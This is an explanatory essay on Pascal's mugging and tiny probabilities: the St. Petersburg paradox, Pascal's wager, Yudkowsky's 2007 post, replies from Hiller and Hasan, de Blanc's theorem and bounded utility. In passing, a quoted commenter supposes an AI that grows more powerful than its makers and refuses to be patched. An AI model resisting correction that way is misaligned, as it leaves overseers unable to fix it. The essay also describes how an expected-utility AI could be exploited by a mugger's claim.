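# Pascal's mugging and the problem of tiny probabilities in arguments about existential risk

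## Background: expected value, prior probabilities and Pascal's wager

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory in which a stranger asks you for five dollars and claims the power to help or harm more people than there are atoms in the known universe. He is almost certainly lying, but a careful person would hesitate to say the chance that he is telling the truth is exactly zero. If you multiply the number of people by even a tiny chance, the product is so large that handing over the five dollars looks like the better choice.

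Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher, named the puzzle in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a post on the group blog Overcoming Bias. He had discussed a variant with friends in 2006 but had no solution that satisfied him, so he asked any analytic philosophers reading the post for theirs. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, retold the story as a short dialogue, *Pascal's mugging* (2009). Bostrom led the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre with a special interest in existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Like the mugger's argument, arguments for reducing existential risk multiply an enormous stake by a small chance, so the puzzle became a standard objection to them.

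### Expected value and utility

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Elizabeth Jackson, gives the example of a bet on a fair coin that pays you $10 on heads and costs you $1 on tails. Its expected value is (0.5 × $10) + (0.5 × −$1) = $4.50, against $0 for declining, so someone who maximises expected value takes the bet. A proportionally larger payoff exactly offsets a lower probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 and a one-in-a-million chance of $1 million both have the same expected value as a certain $1.

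A second million dollars usually matters less to a person than the first, so decision theorists take the same sum over utilities, which are numbers that represent how strongly an agent prefers each outcome, and call the result expected utility. A bounded utility function has an upper and a lower limit, so past some point further gains or losses barely count. An unbounded one has no limit on how good or bad an outcome can count. A limit seems natural enough for money but much less so for lives, because if the billionth life saved matters as much as the first, there is no obvious place to set one.

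Unbounded value was already in trouble three centuries ago. In 1713 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli described a gambling problem that, in its modern form, goes as follows. Someone flips a fair coin until it first lands heads. You win $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and the prize keeps doubling. The chances of these outcomes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so each outcome adds exactly one dollar to the expected value:

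(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The expected value of the St. Petersburg game is infinite, so someone who maximises expected value should give up everything she owns for a single play. But *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that she has a three-in-four chance of winning no more than $4.

Gabriel Cramér, another mathematician, proposed in 1728 that people should value money by the use they can make of it, not by its quantity. He thought twenty million coins were worth no more to a sensible man than ten million. He added that a gentler rule would also work. Assuming that the worth of money grows with the square root of the amount, he valued the game at about 2.9 coins, in a version whose prizes start at one coin. Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, published a similar solution in 1738 that used a logarithm instead of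 the square root.

Both gentler rules fail when the prizes grow faster. If the player wins 2^n units of utility instead of 2^n dollars, where n is the number of flips, the prizes grow fast enough to offset any diminishing taste for money, and the sum is infinite again. Cramér's ceiling keeps it finite. If no outcome can be worth more than 2^20, or 1,048,576, units, the first twenty outcomes add one unit each. All the later ones, which have a combined chance of 1 in 1,048,576, add one more, so the game is worth 21 units.

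The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1970 that a rational agent's utility function has to be bounded for this reason. Sources disagree about whether the standard axioms of decision theory already require a bound. The dispute is over continuity, the axiom that if you prefer C to B and B to A, you are indifferent between B for certain and some gamble between A and C. A prize of infinite value violates it. Let A be nothing, B a dollar and C the infinite prize. Any gamble with a chance of C is better than the dollar, and a gamble with no chance of C is worse, so none is exactly as good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the utility function must be bounded, whereas Hájek and Jackson hold that continuity is consistent with unbounded utility. Hájek and Jackson seem to be right on the narrow point, because prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on have no upper limit, yet each is finite.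 But the St. Petersburg gamble as a whole has infinite expected utility. An agent who has to rank such gambles and wants to keep continuity therefore needs a bounded utility function, but one who only ever faces gambles with finitely many outcomes does not.

Some critics dismiss the St. Petersburg game as impossible. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey wrote that anyone who offers it is a liar, since no bank could cover the prizes. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson replied in 2012 that doubting the offer doesn't remove the paradox, because your expected utility from accepting is still infinite if you give any probability above zero to the offer being genuine. The same difficulty arises with Pascal's mugger.

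### Prior probabilities and evidence

The other number in the multiplication is the probability that the stranger is telling the truth. A prior probability is the probability you give to a claim before you see the evidence. To update it, you express it as odds and multiply by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The result is the new odds.

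Suppose that a woman says she can foretell coin flips, and that you give this a prior of 2^−20, or 1 in 1,048,576. She then calls twenty flips correctly. If she has the gift, that was certain to happen; if she was guessing, it had a chance of 1 in 1,048,576. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1,048,576 to 1, and it brings your odds from 1 : 1,048,575 to 1,048,576 : 1,048,575, which is even odds to within a hair. (In real life you would by now suspect a trick coin, which is a third hypothesis with a prior of its own.)

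Counting in bits, where one bit is a factor of two, turns multiplication into addition (Yudkowsky 2016, *Bayes' rule*). Her claim starts at −20 bits and the evidence adds 20, so the total is zero, which means even odds. Ten more correct calls would take you to 1,024 to 1 in her favour. An earlier essay, *How Much Evidence Does It Take?* (Yudkowsky 2007), applies the same method to a lottery with 131,115,984 possible combinations. Evidence of 28 bits that a particular ticket will win, a ratio of 268,435,456 to 1, gives that ticket a two-in-three chance. Yudkowsky calculates that reducing the chance of error below 1% takes 34 bits. Ordinary amounts of evidence can therefore overcome a prior of one in a million.

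The mugger provides hardly any evidence of this sort, because a liar who wanted five dollars would say the same things. Your final probability therefore stays close to your prior, and the puzzle depends on how fast the prior should fall as he claims power over more people.

### The complexity penalty and very large numbers

Solomonoff induction, a mathematical version of Occam's razor, provides one exact rule for setting priors. It treats each hypothesis as a computer program that generates the observations and gives it a prior of 2^−n, where n is the length in bits of the shortest such program (the hypothesis's Kolmogorov complexity). The prior halves with every extra bit because the number of possible programs doubles, so each program's share must shrink to keep the total probability from exceeding 1. On this scale, the hypothesis that the woman can foretell coin flips is 20 bits long,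 a generous figure, since nobody could describe a world with clairvoyance in 20 bits.

Yudkowsky's worry in *Pascal's Mugging* starts from what this complexity penalty leaves out. It depends on how long the program is and not on how much time or memory a computer would need to run it. A short program can therefore describe something vast, and mathematicians have very short names for very large numbers. The one that recurs in this literature is the up-arrow notation of the computer scientist Donald Knuth, a shorthand for repeated exponentiation:

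- 3↑3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27
- 3↑↑3 = 3↑(3↑3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987
- 3↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑(3↑↑3), a tower of exponents 7,625,597,484,987 threes tall

The third line is one character longer than the second. The known universe has about 10^80 atoms, a number with 81 digits. A tower of four threes, written 3↑↑4, already has about 3.6 trillion digits, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of more than seven trillion threes.

The complexity penalty is too small to offset the numbers the stranger can name. Suppose his claim, along with whatever strange physics would make it true, takes a million bits to write down. Its prior is then 2^−1,000,000, a decimal with about 301,000 zeros after the point. If he claims to hold 3↑↑4 lives in his hands, the expected number of lives at stake still has about 3.6 trillion digits, because multiplying by the prior removes only about 301,000 of them. To bring the expected number below one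 life, the shortest description of his claim would have to be about 12 trillion bits (1.5 terabytes) long, but he made the claim in one sentence.

### Pascal's wager

The mugging takes its name from an argument in the *Pensées*, the notes that the French mathematician Blaise Pascal left unfinished at his death in 1662. Earlier arguments for religious belief had tried to prove that God exists. Pascal conceded that reason cannot settle the question and argued that you should bet on God anyway, because of what you stand to gain. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* puts the argument in modern form as a choice between two acts, where p is your probability that God exists:

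| | God exists (p) | God does not exist (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | infinite reward | finite |
| Wager against God | finite | finite |

If God exists with probability p, wagering for God has an expected utility of p × ∞ plus a finite term, which is infinite for any p above zero. Wagering against God has a finite expected utility. If rationality requires you to maximise expected utility and to give God's existence some positive probability, then it requires you to wager for God. The argument is attractive because it applies however sceptical you are, as long as you are not certain that God does not exist.

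Denis Diderot made the best-known reply, the many-gods objection, when he wrote that an imam could reason just as well in this way. Pascal had the Catholic God in mind, but his reasoning works equally well for any deity who offers an infinite reward, and such deities are easy to invent. The philosopher James Cargile suggested one for every real number, each of whom prefers contemplating that number to any other activity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mentions a god who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who do not. Once two incompatible gods each have some probability and each offer an infinite reward, the calculation no longer favours either. This holds even if you find one of them a billion times more plausible, because any positive probability of an infinite reward has infinite expected value.

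The same feature of infinity undoes the wager even if we consider only one god. In *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, Hájek (2003) considers tossing a coin and wagering for God only if it lands heads. Your expected utility is half of infinity plus half of something finite, which is infinite, just as it is for wagering outright. The same is true of wagering only if your lottery ticket wins, and of having a beer and forgetting about the matter, since there is some chance that you will end up a believer anyway. Every act ties for best, so the argument gives no reason to choose one over another.

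All of this depends on the reward being infinite, but a very large finite reward gives nearly the same conclusion without the defects. Continuity holds, because a small enough chance of a finite prize is worth no more than a dollar. A coin toss between wagering and not wagering is no longer tied with wagering, but is worth about half as much. Hájek also works out how large the reward has to be. Only finitely many people will ever live, so among those who give God some positive probability there is a lowest figure, and a reward large enough to persuade the person who holds it will persuade the others too. Even if that figure is one in a googolplex (a one followed by 10^100 zeros), it is easy to name a large enough reward, since a tower of five threes (3^3^3^3^3) far exceeds a googolplex. A mugger has an easier job than Pascal, because he has to persuade only one person and can ask for her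 probability before he names his figure.

The many-gods objection is weaker against Pascal's mugging, because finite amounts cancel only if they are equal. If an imagined rival to the mugger will do the same amount of good if you refuse to pay, the two offers cancel only if they are exactly equally probable. Let the mugger's number be N, and give his claim a probability of 10^−20 and his rival's 9 × 10^−21. The difference in expected value is N × 10^−21, which for N = 3↑↑↑3 still outweighs any ordinary concern. Hájek and Jackson report that the philosophers Hiller and Hansen defend the cancelling reply, arguing that each mugger has a symmetric counterpart who rewards you for declining, so you should give your wallet to nobody. This reply requires the symmetry to be perfect, and it is hard to see what would justify that when the mugger has actually made his offer and his rival has not.

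## Yudkowsky's 2007 version: a threat to 3↑↑↑↑3 people

In Yudkowsky's post of 19 October 2007, *Pascal's Mugging*, a mugger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use his "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to run a computer program that simulates and kills 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The Matrix is the simulated world in the 1999 film of that name, whose inhabitants think it is real. The example assumes that the death of a simulated person matters as much as any other death.

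The number 3↑↑↑↑3 has one more arrow than 3↑↑↑3, which is an exponential tower of more than seven trillion threes. Getting from 3↑↑↑3 to 3↑↑↑↑3 takes about 3↑↑↑3 rounds of building new towers of threes. The first new tower is 3↑↑↑3 threes high, and the height of each later tower is the value of the one before it.

### Why the complexity penalty fails

The mugger's threat takes one sentence in English, but a program that generates a world where it is true would be long, so the threat's prior probability is far lower than its short wording suggests. Our world would have to be a simulation, run from a world with room for arbitrarily large finite programs, and the mugger would have to be part of our simulation while staying in contact with an operator outside it. The program has to specify all of this, whereas a speaker can say "magic" and rely on the listener to fill in the rest. Yudkowsky illustrates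 the same effect with lightning. Thor sounds like a simpler explanation than Maxwell's equations, but a program that simulates Thor needs a complete mind in it, and the equations take much less code.

Yudkowsky accepts this but doesn't think it helps. He wrote that even if the prior had a string of zeros after the decimal point as long as the Bible, multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 would still give practically 3↑↑↑↑3.

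*Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky 2013) repeats the comparison with two smaller numbers, which make it easier to see where the complexity penalty stops working. The first is a googol, or 10^100. If the mugger claims that a googol lives depend on him, the penalty is large enough to offset the claim. A hypothesis 332 bits long has a prior of 2^−332, or about 10^−100, which brings the expected number of lives down to about one, and every further bit halves it. But 332 bits is only about 42 characters of plain text, too few to describe the physics of a larger universe, let alone the state of mind of an inhabitant who wants five dollars. If the full description takes even 1,000 bits, the expected number of lives is about 10^−201, which is far too small to justify paying him.

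If the mugger claims a googolplex of lives instead, his hypothesis would have to be about 3.3 googol bits long for its low prior to offset them. A googol is about a hundred billion billion times the number of atoms in the observable universe. But the program that describes him needs only a few more bits than before, to raise ten to one more power. The prior therefore falls by a small factor, while the stake rises from 10^100 to 10^(10^100) lives.

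*Pascal's Muggle* gives the general rule that a mugger needs at least two exponentiations to overcome the penalty. The prior for a hypothesis of n bits is 2^−n, so a stake that grew like 2^n would only offset the penalty. A stake that grows like 2^(2^n) more than offsets it, and 3↑↑↑↑3 involves far more than two exponentiations.

### A program that computes the answer

A person who meets this mugger laughs and plans for the most likely case, which is that he is "just a philosopher out for a fast buck". Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that maximises expected utility and reasons by some workable approximation of Solomonoff induction. Such a program has no judgment apart from its instructions, so it would not question a silly one as a human servant might. It multiplies probability by utility and acts on the result, unless somebody has written a step that checks the result for absurdity. If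 a philosopher tried the mugging on it as a joke, the tiny probability that 3↑↑↑↑3 lives were at stake would dominate the calculation.

Losing five dollars by mistake would matter little, but the same arithmetic would lead the machine to give up the Earth, because a few billion lives are also negligible compared with the number of people the mugger threatens.

One commenter under the post thought that such an AI would be harmless because it would have to weigh every hypothesis as complex as the mugger's before acting, and so would effectively never act. That is a fair description of an exact Solomonoff reasoner, which no computer can run. A practical design has to cut the search short, so its behaviour depends on which possibilities with vast stakes it happens to consider. By describing one aloud, a mugger probably gets the AI to consider it.

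Another suggestion was to give the AI checks that throw out problems of this kind. One participant in the thread objected that such patches only deal with failures someone has already thought of, and stop helping once the AI is more powerful than its makers and refuses to be patched. The prior also has to come from a procedure a computer can carry out, so the designer can't tell the machine to pick whatever probability gives a sensible answer.

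Yudkowsky admitted that he had no better procedure to offer. He wrote that he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay, and he concluded that his mind must not work by Solomonoff induction as he had described it. That left open what standard he was using when he judged its answer wrong. He considered several possibilities: an instinct to resist arguments that anyone could make, a dislike of plans that lose in the likeliest case, and a habit of ignoring very small probabilities. He thought that if he could state his criterion exactly, he might have a solution.

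### A penalty on computing time and space

An obvious repair is to penalise a program for its running time and memory as well as its length. A simulation of 3↑↑↑↑3 people takes at least 3↑↑↑↑3 steps, so a prior inversely proportional to the number of steps would cancel the mugger's stake, however large he made it.

Yudkowsky called this a hack that solves the problem, and asked whether it was true. The rule applies to every hypothesis, including those of astronomers. A program that simulates real galaxies needs an enormous amount of memory, whereas one that paints tiny lights on a backdrop needs very little. A rough simulation of a single human mind takes exponentially less computation than a simulation of quantum physics. Someone who penalised time and memory heavily enough to be safe from the mugger would therefore have to conclude that the galaxies are probably painted on, and perhaps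 that nothing exists outside his own mind. Better telescopes would not help him if both programs produce exactly the same observations, because the likelihood ratio between them is then one and their relative probability depends only on the prior.

Yudkowsky put this as a series of questions, not a proof, and someone could reply with a milder penalty. But a penalty mild enough to allow for the galaxies must also allow very large computations, and it is hard to see how it could do that and still block the mugger's argument. The economist Robin Hanson suggested instead penalising the claim to be able to affect so many other people.

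### The reply that the threat and its opposite cancel

The first serious objection in the comments disputes the link between your five dollars and the deaths, not the size of the probability. Even if the mugger has these powers, it is unclear why paying him would make the deaths less likely. He might kill everyone anyway, or kill them because you paid. Nobody has ever observed a being like this, so nobody knows how one responds to money. The commenter compared paying him to typing the letters QWERTYUIOP. Whoever runs our simulation might wipe out a vast population if you type them, but it is just as possible that he will do it if you don't, so people type them without worrying.

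The objection is stronger when we put it in symbols. Let p be the probability that the 3↑↑↑↑3 people die if you refuse, and q the probability that they die if you pay. The expected number of lives that you save by paying is

(p − q) × 3↑↑↑↑3

If p and q are exactly equal, this is zero however large the stake is, and you should keep the five dollars. The complexity penalty itself gives some reason to expect them to be equal. A program for a being who kills unless you pay and a program for a being who kills if you pay differ only in one condition, so they should be about the same length. Since lengths come in whole bits, an exact tie would not be very surprising.

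Yudkowsky had anticipated this objection in the post. Unless the probabilities "exactly cancel out", he wrote, whatever tiny difference remains will dominate the AI's decision. According to a comment in the thread, this is true even if p − q is only 2^−googolplex. The whole-bit argument also counts against the objection, because if the two programs differ in length by even one bit, one hypothesis is twice as probable as the other.

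Even if the priors were exactly equal, the mugger's threat would be evidence, however faint, that p is greater than q. People do what they say they will do more often than they do the opposite, and a being who planned to kill if you paid would have little reason to ask for payment. One commenter strengthened this evidence by supposing that the same man had mugged you before over minor matters and had always kept his word. Someone replied that your acquaintance would far more likely have developed a brain disease that made him lie. No doubt he would, but the hypothesis that he is telling the truth would still have some probability, and that probability gets multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3.

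A critic in the thread objected that the argument assumes the difference favours paying, when it could as easily favour refusing. The reply was that a negative difference creates the same problem. An AI with a negative difference would keep the five dollars, which looks sensible, but it would also let the Earth be destroyed rather than hand them over.

### The "many muggers" paper

The symmetry argument that Hájek and Jackson mention comes from *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, by Hiller and Hasan (2023), which presents it as a dialogue. Their mugger resembles Bostrom's and promises Pascal days of bliss in return for his wallet.

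Hiller and Hasan have Pascal try a probability that falls as the promise grows. He gives the mugger a chance of 1/(10^6 × (x + 1,000)) of delivering x days of bliss, so the expected value of any promise stays below a millionth of a day. The mugger then announces that for every offer of x days, 2^x of his colleagues are silently making the same offer. This multiplies the expected value by 2^x, so it again grows without limit. Pascal responds by replacing x with 2^x in his formula. This works, but the mugger asks what reason Pascal has for the new formula besides wanting to keep his wallet, and Pascal can't give one.

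A stranger then appears and gives Pascal a better reason to refuse. Somebody else in the alley might give him the same days of bliss for turning the mugger down. This is a wild idea, but so is the mugger's story, and Pascal sees no reason to think it less probable. The mugger's trick was to count one remote possibility and leave out all those on the other side. Once Pascal includes them, each outlandish reward for paying is matched by an equally valuable and equally probable reward for refusing, so he can ignore both.

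This differs from ignoring small probabilities in general, which Hiller and Hasan think is irrational. A frivolous drive has a slight chance of making the climate worse and a smaller chance of making it better, so the two chances don't fully cancel and the risk counts. Similarly, suppose the mugger might knock Pascal out at some point in the next minute. The chance of a blow in any given quadrillionth of a second is negligible, but stepping back lowers it in every one, so nothing cancels and Pascal steps back.

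In the mugger's case, the stranger says that from Pascal's position there is no reason to give one side a greater total than the other, but he admits that if the totals did differ, perhaps Pascal should accept. His reply therefore depends on the mugger's word counting for nothing. Hiller and Hasan argue in a note that it may even count against the mugger, because a being with such powers would hardly bother with a wallet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a being would demand a wallet in one encounter in a million and an ordinary trickster in one in a thousand. The demand then makes it a thousand times less probable that the mugger has such powers.

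That seems right, but it compares beings with powers to people without them. Pascal's decision depends on whether a being with powers would reward him for paying or for refusing. The demand for the wallet makes both less probable. Among beings with powers who do ask for wallets, one who means what he says still seems a little more likely than one who secretly rewards refusal. If so, a difference remains, and with stakes as large as Yudkowsky's, any difference is enough to favor paying. Other beings, who reward refusal without ever making an offer, could in principle cancel this difference, but they would have to cancel it exactly.

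The reply is more persuasive as advice to a person than as a design for a machine. Someone with no figures for either side can reasonably say that she has no grounds to favour one, and refuse to pay. An AI of the kind Yudkowsky described would have figures for both, so it could not refuse for that reason.

### The reply that paying invites more muggers

Other commenters looked at what happens after you pay. If you will pay five dollars in response to a bare assertion with a large enough number in it, anyone can make the assertion as often as they like, and others will learn that you pay. When one commenter wrote that paying would make perfect sense to a true altruist, another asked for five dollars for the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's own research organisation. The natural remedy is a policy of never giving in to threats. An extortionist gains nothing by threatening someone who follows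 it, so that person should receive fewer threats. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* (2010), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this disposes of Yudkowsky's version entirely, provided that you commit in advance to ignore all blackmail and to accept only trades that leave both sides better off.

As it stands, though, the policy is hard to justify by expected value. Losing all your savings to a queue of muggers is a harm of ordinary size, and so is the breakdown of society that one commenter predicted if everybody paid. Both are negligible next to a small probability times 3↑↑↑↑3. Only costs on the same scale as the threat could matter, and the commenters did find some. A person who pays every impostor may have nothing left when a genuine threat arrives, and a reputation for paying might encourage beings with real powers to make more threats. But then the expected harms of paying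 and refusing are both enormous, and nothing guarantees that refusing comes out ahead. One commenter thought that if the sum still favoured paying after counting all the effects on future muggers, then paying would be correct, however absurd it looked.

The policy also doesn't cover a mugger who makes an offer instead of a threat. The 2010 LessWrong post concedes this about Bostrom's version, in which the mugger promises a reward, because that appears to be a trade that benefits both sides. Yudkowsky also switched from a threat to an offer when he retold the story in *Pascal's Muggle*, where a man in the street offers to save 3↑↑↑↑3 people for five dollars.

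The problem can arise without a mugger. Branwen (2009), in *Notes on Pascal's mugging*, separates a flaw that lets other people exploit the agent from the question of how to treat events with a low probability and a high payoff. A policy of refusing can help only with the first problem. A commenter on the 2010 post asked why anyone should wait for the offer, since the next person you meet may be about to bless you enormously if you give him all your money, and the next rock you see may be a superintelligent alien with demands of its own. He concluded that if you are vulnerable to the mugger, you have "already been mugged by your own decision theory".

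Yudkowsky came to regard this as the real problem, and regretted that his 2007 post had not made it clear. Even an agent that refuses every threat and offer has to compare its ordinary options, which it does by adding up utility times probability over all the hypotheses it cannot rule out. The same kind of sum works well for predicting what the agent will see next. No hypothesis can give an observation a probability above one, and the priors shrink quickly as the programs get longer, so long programs contribute almost nothing. Unbounded utilities can grow faster than the priors shrink. A remote hypothesis on which the agent's slightest action affects 3↑↑4 people outweighs all the ordinary ones, a still remoter hypothesis with 3↑↑5 people outweighs that, and so on, so the sum never converges (Peter de Blanc, one of the friends with whom Yudkowsky had discussed the puzzle in 2006, proved a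 related theorem). The agent then has no expected utility to maximise, whether it is deciding how to respond to a mugger or whether to cross the street.

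## The reply that value has an upper limit

If a utility function is bounded, the expected-utility sum always converges, and past a certain point the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number. Peter de Blanc proved that for a wide class of agents, the sum converges only if the utility function is bounded.

### De Blanc's theorem

In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), de Blanc models the world as a box that takes a whole number and returns a whole number. The input stands for an action and the output for what happens. The agent has tried finitely many inputs, and its hypotheses are the functions that match the results so far. To find the expected utility of an untried input, it multiplies the utility of each hypothesis's predicted output by that hypothesis's probability and adds up the products.

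De Blanc assumes that the agent gives every computable function that fits its data a positive probability, no lower than a floor that a computer could calculate from the function's program. The complexity penalty meets this condition because a program n bits long guarantees its hypothesis a prior of at least 2^−n, even if an undiscovered shorter program would make that prior higher. De Blanc also assumes that utility is unbounded, and that its size is always at least that of some computable function that grows without limit.

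The proof needs a quantity that grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. Suppose we number all possible programs and run each one on the untried input. Let B(j) be the largest output from the first j programs, leaving out those that never finish. De Blanc compares B to the Busy Beaver numbers, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. If it failed to do so for some function, we could add a constant to that function and get a computable function F that was always above B. But we can write a program that computes its own place in the numbering, p, and outputs F(p). B(p) is then at least F(p), which is a contradiction.

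De Blanc next turns the program that produced B(j) into a hypothesis about the world. This hypothesis returns the known results on inputs the agent has tried, and on every other input it returns an output whose utility is at least B(j) in size. The conversion is mechanical, so a computer can also calculate a lower bound on the hypothesis's probability. One divided by that bound is computable, so B(j) exceeds it infinitely often. Each time it does, utility multiplied by probability is at least 1 in size, and a sum with infinitely many such terms can't converge.

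The same argument applies to every input the agent has not tried, so the agent cannot use expected utility to choose between them. If the utility function is bounded, no term can be larger than its probability times the bound, and the probabilities add up to 1, so the sum converges. De Blanc concludes that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. A harsher complexity penalty would not change this, because even a prior that fell as fast as 1/(3↑↑n) with the program's length would have a computable lower bound, and B would still overtake it.

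De Blanc's follow-up, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), extends the result to an agent that keeps acting and observing forever. The agent evaluates policies, which are rules for what to do after any history, and its utility depends on its endless sequence of perceptions. If that utility has no upper limit (again in a computable sense), every policy's expected utility is either infinite or undefined, and if the utility has no lower limit either, the expected utility is always undefined. More experience doesn't help, because after any finite history some hypotheses still fit everything so far and predict enormous utilities later.

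De Blanc admits that one of his assumptions is philosophically questionable. His agent cares only about what it perceives, which he compares to caring about your perception of your family rather than about your family. His proof therefore doesn't cover an altruist who worries about people outside the simulation, whom she will never see. Being outside the proof's scope may not help her much, because hypotheses about unseen people can grow in the same way as hypotheses about future perceptions.

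De Blanc lists other ways out. The agent could have an uncomputable utility function, for example one equal to the Kolmogorov complexity of its perceptions, which is unbounded but has finite expectations, though such an agent would presumably prefer random static to any film. The agent could also consider fewer hypotheses. Yudkowsky did this with the St. Petersburg game in the 2007 thread when he pointed out, much as Jeffrey had, that a casino has finite resources. But this works only if you give every world with an unlimited casino a probability of exactly zero, and then no evidence could ever change your mind. De Blanc thinks a bounded utility function may be the simplest approach.

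A bound makes the sums converge, but the agent may still have no best policy. AIXI is a theoretical agent, proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, that plans with a prior like Solomonoff's. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives AIXI a general utility function and requires that function to be continuous to ensure that an optimal policy exists. Continuity means roughly that events far enough in the future make little difference to the total. The paper's example of an agent with no optimal policy is one that ought to take a certain action eventually but always does better by waiting one more step, and never acts if it always waits.

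### McGee's Dutch book

Neel Krishnaswami, a commenter on Yudkowsky's 2007 post, offered a different argument for a bound, citing the philosopher Vann McGee's *An airtight Dutch book* (1999). A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one and that together guarantee a loss. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes McGee's bets as follows. Someone tosses a fair coin until it first lands tails, and the payoffs are in units of utility.

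| Bet | You lose | You win | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if it never lands tails | 3 if tails first comes on toss 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 if tails first comes on toss 1 | 9 if on toss 2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 10 if tails first comes on toss 2 | 21 if on toss 3 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 22 if tails first comes on toss 3 | 45 if on toss 4 | 0.0625 |

The bets continue without end, and each has a positive expected gain, so an agent who considers them one at a time takes them all. If tails first comes up on toss 3, for example, she wins 21 on bet 3 and loses 22 on bet 4, and her other bets are void. Her net loss is 1 no matter when tails first comes up.

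This requires prizes that keep roughly doubling. If no outcome can be worth more than 1,000 units, the bookmaker has to stop after the eighth bet, which has a prize of 765. An agent who has taken all eight bets loses 1 unit if tails comes within the first seven tosses, which has a chance of 127 in 128, and wins 765 if tails first comes on the eighth. Her expected gain is almost 2 units, and she is no longer certain to lose.

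Yudkowsky disagreed in a later post, *Trust in Bayes*. He accepted that an agent should take any finite number of the bets, but saw no reason why it should therefore take infinitely many, since the payoff from all of them isn't the limit of the finite payoffs. He also argued that bounding utility doesn't solve the problem. Suppose your utility can't exceed 1. Someone offers you 0.5 today, then offers to replace it with 0.75 tomorrow, then with 0.875 the day after, and so on. Each swap is an improvement, but if you accept them all you never get anything.

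Arntzenius and colleagues also resist bounding utility, which they regard as a last resort. In their main example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve, who will be expelled from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Whatever she does about the others, she is better off taking any given piece, but taking them all leaves her much worse off than taking none. They conclude that when someone makes infinitely many choices at once, rationality doesn't require her to take the better option in each. The example also gives reason to doubt that unbounded utility causes the problem in McGee's case, because the apple's total value is finite.

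Krishnaswami replied under *Trust in Bayes* that Yudkowsky had misunderstood the argument. He wrote that with bounded utilities, the expected value of all the bets together equals the sum of their separate expected values, which makes it safe to judge each bet by its expected value. Someone who gives that up has to call it rational to accept a Dutch book. This is a real drawback, but Yudkowsky's example of endless swaps shows that infinite sequences of choices cause trouble for agents with bounded utilities too.

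De Blanc's theorem is harder to avoid because it applies to a single decision, without a bookmaker or an infinite sequence of choices. The expected-utility sum for each option fails to converge. Defenders of bounded utility still often start from McGee's proof. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a forum post from October 2025, calls that proof a compelling case for a bound, since agents with unbounded utility "are consistently vulnerable" to such bets, but acknowledges that there is more to consider.

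### Whether a bound changes what you prefer

In his comment on the 2007 post, Krishnaswami also argued that unbounded utility functions give you "zero additional expressive power" over bounded ones. He replaced any nonnegative utility function f with g = f/(f + 1). Because g increases with f, it ranks outcomes in the same order, but it never reaches 1.

This is true of outcomes you can have for certain, but false of gambles. Suppose f assigns 1 to a modest outcome and 9 to a wonderful one, and you can either have the modest outcome for certain or toss a coin for the wonderful one, with 0 if you lose. Under f the toss is worth 4.5, so you take it. Under g the modest outcome is worth 0.5 and the wonderful one 0.9, so the toss is worth 0.45 and you decline it. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant never changes a choice between gambles, but Krishnaswami's formula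 is nonlinear, so it can.

A person who moves from f to g therefore changes her preferences, most of all about small chances of very large payoffs, which are what the mugger offers. Some preferences can't be represented by any bounded utility function. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine a Methuselah who would give up a sure dollar for any chance above zero of living longer, as long as the number of extra years is large enough. If his utility had a ceiling, a small enough chance of even the best outcome would be worth less than the dollar. They think preferences like his seem coherent. But a mugger can take his dollar by promising enough extra years, unless the probability he assigns to the promise falls as the number grows.

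Krishnaswami also concluded, in another discussion, that if utility has a bound, the value of a population can't be the sum of the values of its members, because with enough people the sum would exceed any bound. Yet many altruists believe that the value of saving lives does add up in this way. To the person you save, it makes no difference how many others you have already saved, so it is hard to see why her life should count for less.

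### A worked example

Let the utility of saving n lives be

u(n) = n/(n + K), with K = 10^12

Extra lives start to count for much less at around K, a trillion lives. Utility is almost proportional to the number of lives far below K and almost flat far above it.

| Lives saved | Utility |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000000001 |
| 10^10 | 0.0099 |
| 10^12 | 0.5 |
| 10^16 | 0.9999 |
| 3↑↑↑3 | just under 1 |

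Suppose the mugger asks you to sacrifice one life, and you think he will keep his word with probability p. However many lives he promises, the expected utility of accepting is less than p, while the life you give up is worth about 10^−12. You should therefore refuse whenever p is below about one in a trillion, whether he offers 3↑↑↑3 lives or 3↑↑↑↑3. If he asks for only five dollars, and five dollars would otherwise save a thousandth of a life, the cutoff falls to about 10^−15.

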